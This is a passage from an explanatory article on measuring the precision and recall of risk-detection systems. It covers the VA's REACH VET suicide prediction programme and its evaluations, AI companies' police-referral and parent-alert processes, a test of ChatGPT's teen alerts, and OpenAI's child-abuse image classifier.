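| Precision | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Recall | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Lift | 19 | 145 |
| People listed per case | about 1,850 | 19 |

A lift of 19 is high, but 98.1% of the suicides were among patients not on the list. Even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of only 2.8%, because the list had 35 times as many patients as there were suicides. If outreach had prevented every suicide among patients on the list, the monthly total would have fallen from 179 to about 176.

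A facility's list of about 45 names is a manageable workload. But a facility can expect a suicide among its listed patients within the 30 days only about once in three and a half years, so staff cannot learn from experience whether the model is picking the right people.

Precision looks especially low over a 30-day window. Over six months, 0.28% of the patients who newly reached the list died by suicide, or about one in 360. The programme also aims to prevent attempts, for which precision is much higher, at 5.2% a month. The model was trained to predict deaths, so training it on attempts as well, as Harris and colleagues suggest, might improve the list. The programme was already running during the period their figures cover, which may have lowered the apparent precision, though they think this effect was small.

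### What the outreach achieved

Regression to the mean would flatter a simple before-and-after comparison here, as it did in Camden. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, used a method called triple differences on records of 173,313 patients. It has three steps:

1. They measured how outcomes changed between the six months before patients joined the list and the six months after.
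2. They subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. This removes much of the improvement that would have happened anyway.
3. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and made the same comparison. They subtracted that result too, because people above the cut-off may naturally improve more than people just below it.

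For the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, the changes in percentage points were:

| | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018, with the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| 2014–2015, without it | −7 | −3 | −4 |

The estimated effect is the gap between the two differences, a reduction of 2 points. A comparison of only the listed patients would have given an estimated reduction of 10 points.

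After McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimate grew to 5 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 6. Later papers quote this figure. But the two listed groups had almost the same average age (49.8 and 49.4) and share of men (93% and 94%), so it is strange that the adjustment more than doubled the estimate. The result probably depends on the form of the statistical model. Across the 40,816 patients listed during the study, 2 points would mean about 800 fewer people with a recorded attempt, and 5 points about 2,000.

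The method also assumes that the groups would have followed similar trends without the programme. Before patients joined the list, the groups' trends showed small but statistically significant differences for every outcome except appointments. The appointment results are therefore more reliable, but they are modest. Over six months, listed patients each completed 0.31 more outpatient appointments than expected from the comparison, and their missed-appointment rate was 1 percentage point lower. They also had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among patients without a recent safety plan, the share who got one rose by 8 percentage points with adjustment and 3.6 without it.

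These effects are averages over everyone on the list, including people staff never reached. In March 2017 staff tried to contact 43% of listed patients and reached about a third of the list. By December 2018 they tried to contact 86% and reached 61%. The effect on those they reached was probably larger than the average.

McCarthy and colleagues found no reduction in deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, extended the follow-up to two years and the data to 266,246 observations, and again found none. Their estimates compare the risk of suicide with what it would have been without the programme, so a ratio below 1 is a benefit:

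| Follow-up | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

At two years the data are compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, more than five times as many as they had. The programme could therefore be saving some lives without any study being able to show it. It may also do more for people who attempt suicide than for people who die by it. Dent and colleagues note that those who die are more often older, male and physically ill, and tend to use more lethal methods. If so, a fall in attempts would be a poor guide to whether deaths had fallen.

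### Changes to the veterans' model

An early version of the model used 381 pieces of information about each patient. The developers cut these to 61 with little loss of risk concentration, and froze the weights in 2017. In October 2025 Harris and colleagues reported that the VA's suicide prevention office was working on an update. Harris and colleagues suggested adding information from clinicians' notes and data on the areas where patients live.

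The model also has no information about trouble with the law. Veterans in jail, in court or recently out of prison have a suicide rate of more than 150 per 100,000 a year, about four times the rate for VA patients generally. They still make up 11.8% of the names on the list, though they are only 0.8% of patients. Of the veterans in this group who died by suicide, 17.6% were on the list, but with only three or four deaths a month, the interval runs from 3% to 43%. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes work on a version for these patients.

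### How AI companies decide whom to report

AI companies face a rarer outcome than the VA does and have much less information about each person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users who may be about to hurt someone. Software scans conversations and accounts, and trained staff read what it flags along with the surrounding messages. They then dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

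The company has not published a number for this threshold, such as how many false alarms it would accept to catch one attacker. It describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a time. Flexible criteria may catch more attackers, but they make it hard for outsiders to check whether staff apply them consistently.

The company contacts families at a lower level of danger. Parents can link their account to their teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them when software and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. In July 2026 OpenAI said it would also tell parents when a linked teenager breaks its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. In April it had announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact,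 who would get a message if the user seemed to need support.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar chain of software and human review. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports the company made to American police within about six weeks. On a Friday in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company called the San Francisco police the next Tuesday. The user told a newspaper he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him. The second user, a woman in Florida, wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

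An evaluator could not confidently classify either report as a true case or a false alarm, because a person who has been caught has reason to claim it was a joke whether or not it was. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. Speed matters because a warning four days after an imminent threat may come too late, as many of the sepsis alerts did.

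### What a count of referrals leaves out

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, figures for earlier quarters, or the number of users or conversations behind the referrals.

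If the company had a billion users, 200 referrals would be one per five million. That makes it likely that reviewers discard almost everything the software flags, but it reveals nothing about whether they discard the right things. All of these invented situations would produce the same 200 referrals:

| Referrals about real cases | Real cases in the quarter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
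| 180 | 200 | 90% | 90% |
| 180 | 5,000 | 90% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 25 | 10% | 80% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.4% |

A rise in referrals next quarter would be just as hard to interpret. Violence might have become more common, or the company might have lowered its threshold or gained users.

Outcomes after a referral would help only partly, because the records show no attack both when police prevent one and when the alarm was false. OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. In one, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have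 saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man spent nearly two months in custody. Two selected stories cannot show how common either result is.

In one known missed case, OpenAI staff urged a police referral months before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, but the company's leadership held back, according to *OpenAI Staff Urged Police Referral Months Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Davis, 2026). Brinsa cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the community in April 2026. On Davis's account, the failure came after staff had noticed the danger, so a better detector would not have helped. But one case seen in hindsight cannot show where the referral threshold should be, because staff may have urged referrals for many other users who never hurt anyone.

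The most practical check is to audit the cases that reviewers dismissed. In the example of a billion users, the second review dismisses about 10,000 people, 89 of whom are real cases. An independent team that reread 1,000 of these files at random would find about nine real cases, while random checks of unflagged users would find practically none. Rereading would show only which dismissals look mistaken, since nobody knows what most of these users went on to do, but a company could also check the dismissed users against later arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to reporting referrals by country or the error rates of its system for predicting users' ages.

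### A test with 450 prompts

Outsiders can estimate missed cases by testing a system with invented ones, for which they know the right answer. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for children, posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of them called for a crisis resource. The tests produced two alerts to parents, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). In separate tests on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, conversations of up to an hour produced no alerts.

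OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It also said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because it must check that the adult is the parent. It has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media stood by its findings and said that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert.

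The system's recall should be measured per conversation or per account. Dividing two alerts by 251 serious prompts gives 0.8%, but a prompt may deserve a helpline number without justifying a message to a parent, and one alert can cover a whole conversation. Common Sense Media also found that alerts seemed to depend partly on an account's history, so tests on new accounts may understate how well the system protects a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months. Even so, more than a dozen accounts produced no alert after an hour of talk about suicide. Unless the linking was incomplete on most of them, it is hard to see how the system could reliably warn parents. Repeating the test on accounts that had been linked for weeks would settle the question.

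The test is much weaker evidence about false alarms. Even if none of the other 199 prompts had set off an alert, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. Among ten million teenagers, that would be 150,000 needless messages to parents. Such messages do harm, because some teenagers will stop confiding in anyone, and a few have reason to fear their parents.

### The image classifier

OpenAI has published far better evidence about a different detector. In November 2026 it released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, and offered it free to vetted organisations, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. On images that users had uploaded, the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If both tools find the same number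 of true cases,

new precision ÷ old precision = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.48) = 1.92

so a flag is nearly twice as likely to be right. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and precision would rise from 10% to 19%. False alarms would fall from 900 to 420. Each one avoided spares a reviewer a needless check and a user a needless investigation.

The comparison works without anyone knowing how many abusive images both tools missed. The total number of abusive images is the same for both tools, so if they find the same number, they have the same recall. Two versions of a violence detector could be compared the same way if a company had reviewers read everything that either version flagged. Images are easier to judge, however, because a trained reviewer can usually tell at once whether one shows abuse. Nobody can tell from a threat whether the writer would have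 carried it out, and calling the police can change what the writer does.

Partners who tried the classifier reported figures that are not comparable. Reviewers at fal, an AI company, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as abuse images that nobody had previously identified. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Both figures resemble precision, but the first covers only the highest scores, and a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose image was correctly flagged. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a measure of recall.

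OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs, with sections on precision, known limitations and results for different groups. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier caught about 61% of abusive images of children tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups it reported. At those rates, it would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images of Black children and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups, a gap that an overall comparison with the old tool cannot reveal.

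For most of its safety work, OpenAI publishes only totals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports that the company made to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases between January and June 2026, but no error rates. Rodriguez and colleagues add that other makers of abuse classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools protect Black children any better.
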